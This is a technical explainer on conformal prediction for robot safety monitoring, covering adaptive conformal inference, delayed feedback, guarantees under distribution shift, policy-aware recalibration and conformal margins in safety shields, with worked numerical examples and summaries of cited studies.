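The target miscoverage δ stays fixed, but the program computes each region at a working level δ_t. Its threshold is the 1 − δ_t quantile of the calibration scores. Once the outcome is known, the program updates the level:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. A hit therefore raises the level by γδ, and a miss lowers it by γ(1 − δ). With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a hit adds 0.0005 and a miss subtracts 0.0095, so one miss cancels 19 hits. A lower level gives a wider region. Below zero the region contains every outcome, and above one it is empty.

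Gibbs and Candès also recompute the quantile from recent scores. In a test on share prices, they used the last 1,250 trading days to predict the next day's volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. Over two-year windows, the adaptive regions' coverage strayed from 90% no more than it would by chance if each day had an independent 90% probability of being covered. Regions with a fixed level did much worse on some shares, such as those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

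### Why the miss rate approaches its target

If the level falls below zero, the region contains every possible outcome, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. If the level exceeds one, the region is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Adding up T updates gives δ_{T+1} = δ_1 + γT(δ − m), where m is the share of misses. Rearranged, this is

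m − δ = (δ_1 − δ_{T+1}) / (Tγ).

Because δ_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the miss rate differs from δ by at most

(max(δ_1, 1 − δ_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof doesn't use probability or assume anything about where the data come from, so it also holds in closed loop, even if the region itself changes how the robot drives.

For δ = δ_1 = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 96/T. It still allows a miss rate of 14.6% after 1,000 steps, and takes 9,600 steps, or 16 minutes at ten steps per second, to shrink to one percentage point. The bound is this loose mostly because it also covers miss rates below δ. The miss rate can exceed δ only if the level ends lower than it started, and the level can only fall from 0.05 to −0.01. The excess is therefore at most 6/T, which allows a miss rate of 5.6% after 1,000 steps and shrinks to one percentage point after one minute. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled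 Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) states the two sides separately in this way.

### Bursts of misses

The guarantee doesn't cover any particular step, and the misses can occur consecutively. Suppose every braking step on the wet floor has an error of 0.2 m/s, more than any calibration score. Six misses in a row lower the level from 0.05 to −0.007, and the region becomes infinite. Those six steps take 0.6 s, in which the robot would travel 0.84 m, so if it started braking 0.8 m from the wall, it would hit the wall before the region became infinite.

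A quiet period beforehand makes the burst longer. After 400 hits in a row, for instance during 40 s of smooth cruising, the level is 0.25. Pushing it below zero then takes 27 misses in a row.

The long-run miss rate can also be right while every region is useless. If the engineer never adds wet-floor errors to the calibration set, each infinite region is a hit, which raises the level until it returns to zero. The threshold is then the largest dry-floor error, so the next braking step misses. From then on, one miss follows every 19 infinite regions, which makes the miss rate exactly 5%. Calibrating on recent scores avoids this because the threshold can then settle near 0.2 m/s.

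A larger step size shortens the burst. With γ = 0.05, two misses in a row make the region infinite, even if they happen by chance on a dry floor. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 and found that much smaller values behave like a fixed level. They also derive a bound on the typical coverage error at a single step when the environment changes randomly over time. The best γ for this bound is √(2c), where c is the average change per step in the level that would give exact coverage. If c is 0.00005, the best γ is 0.01, but an engineer rarely knows c in advance.

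### Forecasts with delayed outcomes

When the program forecasts half a second ahead, it must wait five steps for the outcome before it can use that forecast to update the level. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a rule that computes δ_{t+τ} from δ_t, where τ is the delay in steps. With τ = 5, the rule runs five independent copies of the method, so forecasts 1, 6, 11 and so on share one level, and forecasts 2, 7, 12 and so on share another. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles delays with the same kind of split.

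Each copy receives a fifth of the outcomes, so the bound becomes five times as large. In the example, reaching the two-sided margin of one percentage point now takes 48,000 steps. Bursts of misses can also last longer, because each copy needs six misses before its region becomes infinite, for a total of 30 missed forecasts, or three seconds.

The alternative is to keep one shared quantity and update it whenever any outcome arrives. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a bound for a rule of this kind that adjusts the width directly, and each step of delay adds only 1/T to that bound. With a single shared level, the robot's burst would end after ten missed forecasts, six with known outcomes and four already under way. But the outcomes of those four would then lower the level to −0.045, and the region would stay infinite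 for about nine seconds.

Late feedback helps only if the errors still behave as they did when the program made the forecast. El Halabi and Brandt simulated errors with different correlation times, meaning the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. Large step sizes worked best when the feedback delay was much shorter than the correlation time, but small step sizes usually worked best once the two were about equal. With independent errors, a large step size made a combined measure of width and misses about 7% worse and brought no benefit. A floor that stays wet for minutes leaves time for delayed feedback to help, whereas feedback about a single bump arrives after the bump is over.

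They also simulated abrupt changes. With longer delays, coverage fell further but didn't always take longer to recover. After the average error jumped by four standard deviations, coverage recovered in 131 steps with a delay of five steps and in 114 with a delay of 40, probably because they had chosen a larger step size for the longer delay. Much of this recovery time comes from measuring coverage over the last 100 observations.

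Delayed forecasts also overlap. Two successive five-step forecasts share four steps, so their errors tend to be similar. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, use this dependence to anticipate part of the next error. With this step, their method's intervals were often narrower than without it, especially at longer horizons, and coverage was similar.

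### Width as a mismatch signal

An adaptive region compensates for the model mismatch that a detector is meant to find. On a floor that stays wet, the robot ends up outside the region several times in a row, the region widens, and the miss rate returns to 5% although the model is as wrong as before. An alarm based on the long-run miss rate would therefore not go off. The program has to monitor the level δ_t or the width of the region instead.

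The level also fluctuates when nothing is wrong. With independent misses at the target rate and the settings above, its standard deviation is about 0.015. Starting from the normal level, it would take five wet braking steps in a row to trigger an alarm at δ_t < 0.01. Chance misses would occasionally trigger it too, and the theorem on misses doesn't limit how often. Calibrating on whole dry runs does, as with one-step errors. Each run's score is its lowest level, and every run has to start at the same level.

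The prediction region can return to its normal width while the mismatch persists. El Halabi and Brandt used signed errors, so their regions could shift to one side as well as widen. When the spread of the errors grew, the region stayed wide until the spread shrank again. When the average error jumped, the region widened sharply and then narrowed around the new average. Wet braking causes a jump in the average error, since the real speed is always about 0.2 m/s above the prediction. After adapting, the region would be nearly as narrow as on a dry floor, but its centre would be about 0.2 m/s above the prediction. The program should therefore keep the alarm on after the first trigger, or monitor the region's centre as well as its width.

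A wider region also doesn't show what caused the widening. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracked predictions of quality scores for AI agents. After a new release of the coding tool Windsurf, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over 48 hours. They also widened at weekends and on holidays, when there was less social-media data to score.

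The simplest remedy is to run a second test with the original dry-floor threshold, which can raise an alarm after one wet step. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses a similar idea to decide when to restart calibration. It holds a threshold fixed and measures how far the coverage departs from the target. It does this over many stretches of time with different starting points, because upward and downward drifts can cancel out when every stretch starts at the same point.

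Adapting the prediction region can correct its coverage, but it does not make the alarm's scores exchangeable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) makes this distinction for monitors that share their scores with a model that is still learning. Scores from overlapping forecasts are correlated, so a test that assumes exchangeability can give too many false alarms even if the region has the right coverage.

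### Unfamiliar dynamics that are still safe

Lin and colleagues question whether a robot needs a mismatch alarm to prevent accidents. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. They counted a run as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps.

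On average, the controller coped with changes in the pole's mass but did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. In many settings, the runs looked very unlike the training runs but their robustness values stayed high, so an alarm for unfamiliar trajectories would have interrupted many safe runs. Such an alarm would still be correct about the mismatch. Also, 20 steps is a short test, since a controller can cope with a change at first and fail later.

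Their monitor instead predicts the robustness value of the next five steps, as in the direct method, and sets its margin by adaptive conformal inference with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. It also saves cases with large prediction errors for incremental learning. A clustering algorithm sorts these cases into groups, and a new predictor learns from each group. At runtime, the monitor picks the predictor whose training data best match the recent states. Keeping the old predictors matters because the retrained ones predicted better at corners but worse on straight sections.

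### Two simulated race cars

The first test used an F1Tenth car, a small model racing car, that had to stay 0.3 m from the walls of a corridor 1.5 m wide. The researchers removed some of its laser distance readings or added noise to them. In the second test, a car trained with one other vehicle on the track encountered up to five. The cars' physics stayed the same, but the controllers received unfamiliar inputs and drove differently, so the predictors received new trajectories.

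The table shows recall, the share of violations with an alarm, followed by precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Five readings missing | Strong noise | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Split conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
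| Adaptive with incremental learning | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

With missing readings, adaptation alone achieved no higher recall than split conformal prediction. The fixed margin already covered 88% of outcomes, close to the 90% target, so the update had little to correct. The remaining errors probably occurred mostly at dangerous moments, which average coverage doesn't reveal. Incremental learning raised recall from 56% to 94% but lowered precision from 92% to 76%. It raised precision in the other two settings, though about four in ten alarms were still false with five other cars. The complete monitor raised alarms an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a possible five.

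The new predictors learned from runs in the changed conditions. When readings were missing, runs that ended in a crash accounted for 80% of the training loss. To get such runs for a real car, the car would have to crash or its engineers would have to simulate the same fault.

Coverage at the 90% target was:

| Setting | Split conformal | Robust conformal |
|---|---|---|
| F1Tenth, unchanged | 92% | 41% |
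| F1Tenth, five readings missing | 88% | 37% |
| F1Tenth, strong noise | 72% | 37% |
| Race car, unchanged | 83% | 52% |
| Race car, five other cars | 64% | 39% |

The adaptive method's coverage stayed within its theoretical limits in the settings that Lin and colleagues plot. They attribute the robust method's failure to shifts larger than it allows, and they estimated such shifts in every setting, even the unchanged ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because robust conformal prediction enlarges the region that split conformal prediction gives, so with the same calibration scores it can't cover less, whatever the shift. The two methods must have differed in some other way, perhaps through a programming error, so the comparison is poor evidence against the robust method.

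The adaptive guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the monitor's alarms, because the algorithm compares each newly known error with the current threshold, while the monitor made its alarm decision five steps earlier with an older one. El Halabi and Brandt's algorithm avoids this mismatch by storing each region with its level until the outcome arrives. The guarantee is also loose over short runs. An F1Tenth run lasts at most 200 steps, and if the level is reset for each run, the bound allows a miss rate of 20.5% over a run of that length.

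### Policies that switch when the threshold grows

A robot can also respond to a growing threshold by changing how it drives. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses quantile tracking, which updates the threshold q itself instead of the level. A miss raises q by η(1 − δ) and a hit lowers it by ηδ, where η is the step size and δ is the target miss rate. With η = 0.02 m/s, eight misses during wet braking raise q from 0.06 to about 0.21 m/s. Over any window of W steps, the miss rate exceeds δ by at most (B + η)/(ηW), where B is the largest possible score. For a ten-step braking manoeuvre with B = 0.5 m/s, this bound is above 100%, so it does not limit the miss rate.

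Huang and colleagues' car follows a fast policy until the predicted risk plus q reaches a limit, then switches to a cautious one. The theory assumes that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that if q stays above some value for long enough, the miss rate over that period falls below δ. A robot might achieve this by slowing down, because slow motion is easier to predict. They state that their switching policy meets the assumption by design, but whether it does depends on how the cautious policy behaves. On the wet floor, full braking produces the same error of 0.2 m/s per step at any speed until the robot stops, so the robot would also have to brake gently. The robot can still collide when the guarantee holds, because the guarantee only limits the rate of prediction misses.

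On a simulated motorway with 50 other cars, the team trained all policies at 20 to 30 m/s and then allowed higher speeds. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 s.

| Policy | Average duration, up to 30 m/s | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 33.6 s | 19.4 s | 13.3 s |
| Learned policy that receives q | 32.2 s | 25.0 s | 20.1 s |
| Switching policy | 38.7 s | 37.8 s | 34.9 s |

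The switching policy averaged 24 to 25 m/s, compared with 29 to 36 m/s for the other two, so part of its advantage came from driving slowly. But at equal durations, it drove faster than five alternatives, including one that used the same prediction without q. The learned policies probably did worse because q was small throughout their training, so they never learned what to do when it was large.

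The team also tested switching with a four-legged robot whose camera lost track of the robot's position at high speed. Slowing down when the threshold grew generally reduced the tracking error, but the robot followed each route only three times per condition.

A robot can also respond by asking a person for help. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm does this when its prediction region becomes wide. The robot had learned to wipe along a straight line, and when its teacher switched to a zigzag, the region widened and the robot asked more often. Because the person answers only some of the time, the method divides each update by the probability of receiving an answer. If that probability is one tenth, each answer counts ten times as much.

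If a shield always stops the robot in a certain situation, the same correction cannot recover what would have happened without the stop. The probability of observing that outcome is zero, so there is no data to weight.

### Newer updates

Most later variants are designed to react faster without making the region unstable. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) tune the step size during operation, so the engineer doesn't need to know how fast the environment changes. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that its method's coverage stayed near 90% after an abrupt change in simulated data, while the comparison methods took longer to recover.

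The basic update treats a speed error of 0.07 m/s and one of 2 m/s alike if both are misses. Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore make the correction depend on the size of the error. They add an opposing correction, based on the quantile of recent scores, to keep single outliers from changing the threshold too much. On most of their eight datasets, their method gave narrower intervals with coverage close to the target. However, their bound on the long-run miss rate contains a constant term that doesn't shrink with time. Choosing weak corrections can make this term small, but it also gives up some of the faster response.

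## Guarantees that survive a bounded or known shift

Adaptive conformal inference controls the long-run miss rate under any change but gives no guarantee for the next run. An engineer who knows something about what has changed since calibration can get such a guarantee.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

If all calibration runs come from one distribution and the next run comes independently from another, coverage drops by at most the total variation distance between the two, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. Suppose a pipe starts to leak after calibration and wets the floor in 8% of runs. The distance is then at most 0.08, so a 95% bound still covers at least 87% of runs. If the floor is wet in every run, the distance can be close to 1, and the guaranteed coverage can fall to zero.

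Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, also allow the calibration cases to differ from each other, as they do when a robot's tyres wear down over months. Each calibration case i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the engineer fixes without looking at the data. The new case gets weight 1 and counts as an infinitely large score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches a share 1 − δ of the total. Coverage then falls below 1 − δ by at most

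(w₁D₁ + … + wₖDₖ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₖ),

where Dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, Dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

Suppose the robot makes one calibration run a day for 99 days, and wear adds 0.001 to the distance for each day of a run's age. With equal weights, coverage can fall by up to 9.9 percentage points. If the weights shrink by 4% per day of age, it can fall by up to 4.5 points. The weights can't shrink much faster, because the threshold is finite only if the new case, which has weight 1, holds at most a share δ of the total weight. The other weights therefore have to add up to at least 1/δ − 1, which is 19 for δ = 0.05. If they shrink by 5% per day, they add up to only 18.9, so the threshold is infinite.

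On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version's coverage stayed close to the target. Fixed weights do not reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable, as Angelopoulos and colleagues also note.

Barber and colleagues prove a sharper version that requires only the scores to be similar, not the data. If somebody repaints the floor, the new camera images may have a distance of 1 from the old ones. But if the braking model ignores colour, its errors keep the same distribution and coverage doesn't change.

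### Reweighting for a known shift

Under covariate shift, the frequencies of states and actions change, but the physics stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how often its input occurs in deployment relative to calibration. If the ratio is exactly right, the weighting restores 1 − δ coverage.

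In an example with 100 calibration steps, the robot brakes in 10% of them, while a new policy brakes in 40% of its steps. The ten braking errors range from 0.03 to 0.12 m/s in increments of 0.01, and all cruising errors are smaller.

| Kind of step | Calibration steps | Likelihood ratio | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 90 | 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 | 60 |
| Braking | 10 | 0.4/0.1 = 4 | 40 |

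Without weights, the threshold at δ = 0.05 is the 96th smallest score, 0.08 m/s. It covers all the cruising steps and about six in ten braking steps, or 84% of all steps under the new policy. With weights, the threshold depends on the new step, because that step's weight is included in the total and assigned to an infinite score. If the robot is braking, the total weight is 104, and 95% of that is 98.8. The weights of the scores up to 0.11 add up to only 96, so the threshold is 0.12 m/s. If the robot is cruising, the total is 100.67, and 96 is more than 95% of that, so the threshold is 0.11 m/s.

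Here, a new state with a ratio above 5.3 would hold more than 5% of the total weight, so its threshold would be infinite. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes how weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage vary more between calibration sets. The usual estimate of this size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example this is 100²/200, so the 100 steps count as about 50.

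The largest ratio alone can overstate the effect of a shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds based on the maximum divide the effective size of the calibration set by about 21. But the shift increases the region's share of cases only from about 0.05% to about 1%, and by the usual estimate the effective size falls by less than a fifth. The paper also studies clipping, which caps the ratio at a chosen level.

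The weak point is the ratio, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) assumes is known but an engineer usually has to estimate. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in the physics. If the dry-floor data contain no wet braking, reweighting them can't provide information about braking on a wet floor.

### When only the policy changes

The likelihood ratio for a single step depends on how often each policy reaches that state, and so on the unknown dynamics. For a whole run, it doesn't. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the physics produces the next state. A change of policy affects only the action probabilities. When one divides the new probability of a run by the old one, everything else cancels, which leaves

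[π_new(u₁ given x₁) / π_old(u₁ given x₁)] × … × [π_new(u_H given x_H) / π_old(u_H given x_H)].

An engineer who knows both policies can therefore weight recorded runs without knowing anything about friction or brakes. The old policy must have chosen its actions partly at random, with some probability for every action the new policy might take, which rules out a deterministic controller. The new run's own weight is unknown until the run ends. A mismatch test on the finished run can use that weight, but a planner that needs a bound in advance has to assume the largest possible weight.

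The product degenerates over long episodes. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one picks the first with probability 55% or 60%. The table shows the approximate effective sample size of 1,000 recorded runs.

| Steps per run | New probability 55% | New probability 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 905 | 676 |
| 50 | 608 | 141 |
| 100 | 370 | 20 |
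| 200 | 137 | a few |

At ten steps per second, 100 steps last ten seconds, so this repair suits short runs and small policy changes. It is hardly usable for a long run with a substantially new policy.

### A limit on the size of the shift

If the engineer can't say how the distribution has changed, a limit on the size of the change is enough for a weaker repair. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, build a predictive monitor that tolerates any shift up to such a limit. Their theory covers a whole family of distance measures called f-divergences. For total variation distance, the adjusted quantile simplifies to the score of rank

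⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + d)⌉,

where k is the number of calibration runs and d the largest shift allowed. This is ordinary split conformal prediction at the stricter level δ − d. A finite threshold therefore takes at least 1/(δ − d) − 1 runs. Turned round, k runs tolerate a shift of at most δ − 1/(k + 1). For δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Largest shift d | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 33 |
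| 0.04 | 99 |
| 0.049 | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | no number is enough |

In the last row, no finite bound can guarantee 95% coverage because a shift of 0.05 can make the error arbitrarily large in 5% of runs. The leaking pipe's shift may be as large as 0.08, so a finite 95% bound is also impossible there in the worst case, but 49 runs are enough for a finite 90% bound.

The direct version of the monitor still calibrates the error in the predicted robustness value, and only the threshold changes. In the indirect version, giving each of H future steps its own miscoverage of δ/H would require the tolerated shift to be smaller than δ/H, which is 0.00025 for 200 steps and δ = 0.05. Zhao and colleagues therefore score each run by its largest scaled error, either in the states or directly in the predicates. Searching a region of states for the worst case can be overly cautious, and the predicate version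 avoids that search.

The first test of the direct monitor used a simulated F-16 flight with noise added to the altitude. When the noise's standard deviation rose from 3 to 3.5 feet, only the adjusted threshold reached the 80% target.

The main study used a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up a 3 cm cube, shows it to a human inspector at moderate speed and puts it down at a target. To create the shift, the researchers moved the cube's starting area by 1 cm in each of two directions. They calibrated on 1,500 runs and repeated the test 50 times, with 200 shifted runs each time. The direct monitor's estimated shift was 0.051, which moves its threshold from the 1,201st smallest score to the 1,278th. Without this adjustment, a shift of that size could lower coverage from 80% to about 75% at worst. The indirect monitors, which used an estimate of 0.076, covered more than 80% of runs.

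The estimates are plausible. The two starting areas have a total variation distance of about 0.098, and distances between scores can't exceed that if nothing else changes. (The study left out runs in which the arm failed to place the cube, so it says little about failed grasps.)

Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing 800 scores from each setting, but only to check the theory. In practice, they suggest treating d as a tuning parameter. An engineer with 800 runs from the new setting doesn't need a robust bound, because those runs can serve as the new calibration set. The method is useful when such runs don't exist, but that is also when d is hardest to justify.

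### A limit on the effect of a policy update

When the shift comes from the robot's own controller, an engineer can try to calculate its size. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do this for a car among pedestrians, who move differently when the car has a new plan. They treat this change in movement as a perturbation and use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges a prediction region so that it still covers the outcome after any perturbation up to a given size. Papers abbreviate both this method and adaptive conformal inference as ACP.

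The work proceeds in episodes, each consisting of many runs with the same plan:

1. Start with a radius so large that the first plan is known to be safe.
2. Carry out the current plan many times, and compute the conformal threshold q of the errors in predicting the pedestrian's path.
3. Set the next radius to at least q plus S times the change in plan. The change is the largest difference between the old and the new action at any time step, and S is a sensitivity constant that limits how far a pedestrian's path can move per unit of change.
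4. Compute the new plan with this radius and repeat.

The next radius depends on the next plan, which depends on the next radius. One way out is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition. The other assumes that the plan changes by at most L for each unit of change in the radius. With κ = S × L, the smallest safe choice after a radius r is

- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, and
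- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r, which requires κ < 1.

Take the robot whose 95% error bound is 0.30 − 0.5C metres when its planner uses the margin C, so that the true κ is 0.5. Starting from a safe margin of 0.40 m, the margins are:

| Round | Plain recalibration (m) | Robust update, κ = 0.5 (m) | Robust update, κ = 0.9 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
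| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Plain recalibration reduces the margin to 0.10 m in the second round, when the robot needs 0.25 m. The robust margin never falls below what the robot needs, and overestimating κ only slows it down.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges, up to sampling error, if κ is below 1/3. This sufficient condition comes from the case where the radius has to grow and the update can overshoot. In the table, where the radius only shrinks, much larger values of κ work.

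The assumptions are strong. The motion of the car and of the pedestrians must have known Lipschitz constants, and the car's plan must be open-loop, so the car doesn't react to pedestrians during an episode. The sensitivity constant S can also become very large, because differences compound at every step. For the paper's simulated pedestrian, a rough calculation from the simulation's equations gives S ≈ 190 over 50 steps if the car always stays at least 0.8 units away. Changing the car's speed command by 0.01 would then add 1.9 to the radius. Estimating S from data instead, which the paper allows, gives usable radii but makes the guarantee depend on the estimate.

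In the car simulation, the robust update maintained coverage while the shrinking radius improved the plans' objective values. The search and the formula led to the same final radius. In the quadcopter simulation, which used 200 runs per episode, the radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, and the reward for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.7. Rules that kept the first calibrated radius of 1.31 m gave lower rewards.

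The quadcopter results don't strictly follow from the theory. The researchers set κ to 0.6, above the limit for guaranteed convergence, and the quadcopter reacted to its current state at every step. They also calibrated a 90% radius for each of five neighbours and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each neighbour, but not for all five at once. To cover all five, the score should be the largest error among them. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%.

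### Barrier and Lyapunov controllers

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* applies the same scheme to errors in a robot's own dynamics model. It covers controllers based on barrier functions, which keep the system in a safe set, and on Lyapunov functions, which measure distance from a target state and must shrink over time. Each run's score is its largest model error, and the controller uses the conformal threshold as a margin.

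A small example in the paper shows how a margin calibrated under the wrong policy can make a safe system unsafe. The state x has to stay at or above zero. In the model, a positive action u increases x, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive action decreases it. The calibration policy always uses a small negative action, which increases x, and every run is safe. The errors on these runs are large because the model has the wrong sign for the effect of u, so the margin is large too. The large margin makes the barrier controller choose a strong positive action, which is safe according to the model but decreases x in reality. With the paper's settings, every run leaves the safe set.

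The robust update prevents such a jump by accounting for the change in policy, using a sensitivity constant that again grows exponentially with the length of the run. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin settled at about 2.38 within two episodes. The table shows how many runs had model errors within the margin; the target was 90%.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% |
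| Recalibrate each episode | 87.2% |
| Robust update | 99.8% |

None of the three methods led to a collision in the maze, despite the loss of coverage. The robust update was also more cautious than necessary. With 200 runs per episode, the correction for 95% confidence in the actual threshold by itself raises the calibrated level from 90% to about 98.7%. On a simulated pendulum, calibrating once worked well, while a controller without any margin failed to stabilise the pendulum.

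### Limiting the policy instead of the bound

The methods so far accept a new policy and enlarge the bound to suit it. Conformal policy control, by Prinster and colleagues, fixes the acceptable risk and limits how far the policy may change. It starts from a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and an untested policy π₁ that promises more reward. The deployed policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

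min(π₁, b × π₀),

so no action can become much more likely than under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy overtakes a pedestrian in 10% of encounters and waits in 90%, while the untested policy overtakes in 80%.

| Limit b | Encounters in which the robot overtakes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 80% |

To choose the limit b, the program starts at the safest value and raises it step by step. At each value, it estimates the risk by reweighting the recorded losses and adding the worst possible loss for the new case, multiplied by the largest weight that case could have. It stops at the last value before the estimate first exceeds the tolerance. A setting can be chosen only if every more cautious setting also passes, which counters the bias towards policies whose risks are underestimated.

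The theorem bounds the expected loss by the tolerance plus a term that grows with how much replacing one calibration case can change b. The theorem requires exact weights, which account for every order in which the past policies could have produced the data. Computing these weights is infeasible, so the experiments use an approximation.

One experiment chose which records to learn from in three datasets, including one on robot-arm kinematics. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at its 20% limit while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unrestricted policy. In a second experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial test problem modelled on protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better solutions than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.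 None of the experiments involved a moving robot, and a 60% tolerance that is acceptable for failed designs would be too high for collisions.

Guo and colleagues aim for a policy whose risk is below the limit with high probability, not just on average. They approximate the weights with a table that assigns each past case to each position in the sequence, with rows and columns that each sum to one. They tested the method on breast-cancer diagnosis with a 4% limit on the miss rate, on choosing investments, and on safety questions for a language model. It met its probability targets in all three and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. The sequence of models in the language task was fixed in advance, so that test involved no feedback from the data to the policy. When they filtered false claims from medical answers, Prinster and colleagues' average-risk rule didn't keep the risk below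 the limit with the desired probability. An existing high-probability method did, but it discarded more true claims.

Both papers assume that actions don't influence which situations come next. That is reasonable for separate patients or questions, but not for a robot, whose braking affects its next position. Treating a whole run as one decision would avoid this problem, but the weights would then degenerate as described above.

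### Testing the assumed limit

Each of these guarantees depends on a number the engineer supplies, such as a likelihood ratio, a maximum shift, a sensitivity constant or the risk of a safe policy. A mismatch alarm can show that this number is wrong. Suppose an alarm threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 5% per run on the dry floor, and the engineer assumes a shift of at most 0.03. Each deployment run should then have at most an 8% chance of raising an alarm. If 10 of 50 independent runs raise one, the assumption is very likely false, because the chance of 10 or more alarms would be below 1% if it were true.

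The absence of alarms doesn't confirm the assumption. If the floor is wet in 5% of runs, there is about an 8% chance that 50 runs include no wet floor. Even with many more runs, the alarm rate measures only how often scores cross the threshold, and two distributions can have the same alarm rate but differ a lot elsewhere. Tests can't confirm a sensitivity constant either. They disprove it if switching between two plans changes a pedestrian's path by more than the constant allows, but pairs of plans that stay within the limit don't show that untested plans will too. Prinster and colleagues recommend conformal test martingales to watch for changes in the situations a policy meets. These can provide evidence of a change but can't confirm that none has occurred.

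Deployment runs can bound the miss rate directly, without any assumption about the shift. With a fixed threshold, 59 independent runs without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. But this holds only for the policy and conditions of those runs. After the next policy update or leak, the guarantee again requires an assumed limit on the shift, which those runs can't verify.

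## Conformal margins inside a safety shield

A shield has to judge actions before the robot takes them, so it can use only predictions and a bound on their error. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, by Kwon, Ingebrand, Topcu and Feng, presents such a shield for robots whose friction, mass and other physical properties vary between episodes. The robot can't measure these hidden parameters and has to infer them from how it moves.

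### From recent transitions to an action

The dynamics model is a function encoder, which writes the next state as a weighted sum of a few neural networks called basis functions:

f̂(x, u) = b₁g₁(x, u) + … + b_m g_m(x, u).

The researchers train the networks g in advance on 1,000 episodes with varied physics, then leave them alone. While the robot runs, the program only fits the weights b to recent transitions by least squares, which is fast. The policy also receives the weights, as a description of the current physics. Each step then goes as follows:

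1. **Quick check.** If the robot is too far from any danger for one action to cause a violation, carry out the policy's action.
2. **Sample.** Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the policy.
3. **Predict** the next state for each candidate.
4. **Score.** Take the predicted value of the safety measure h and subtract 2LΓ_t. Γ_t is the current bound from adaptive conformal inference, and L is the most that h can change per unit of distance.
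5. **Choose** at random among the few best candidates with a positive score. If no score is positive, take the candidate with the highest one.

The margin contains a factor of 2 because the model predicts both the robot's position and the obstacle's. Each can be wrong by Γ_t, so the distance between them can be wrong by 2Γ_t.

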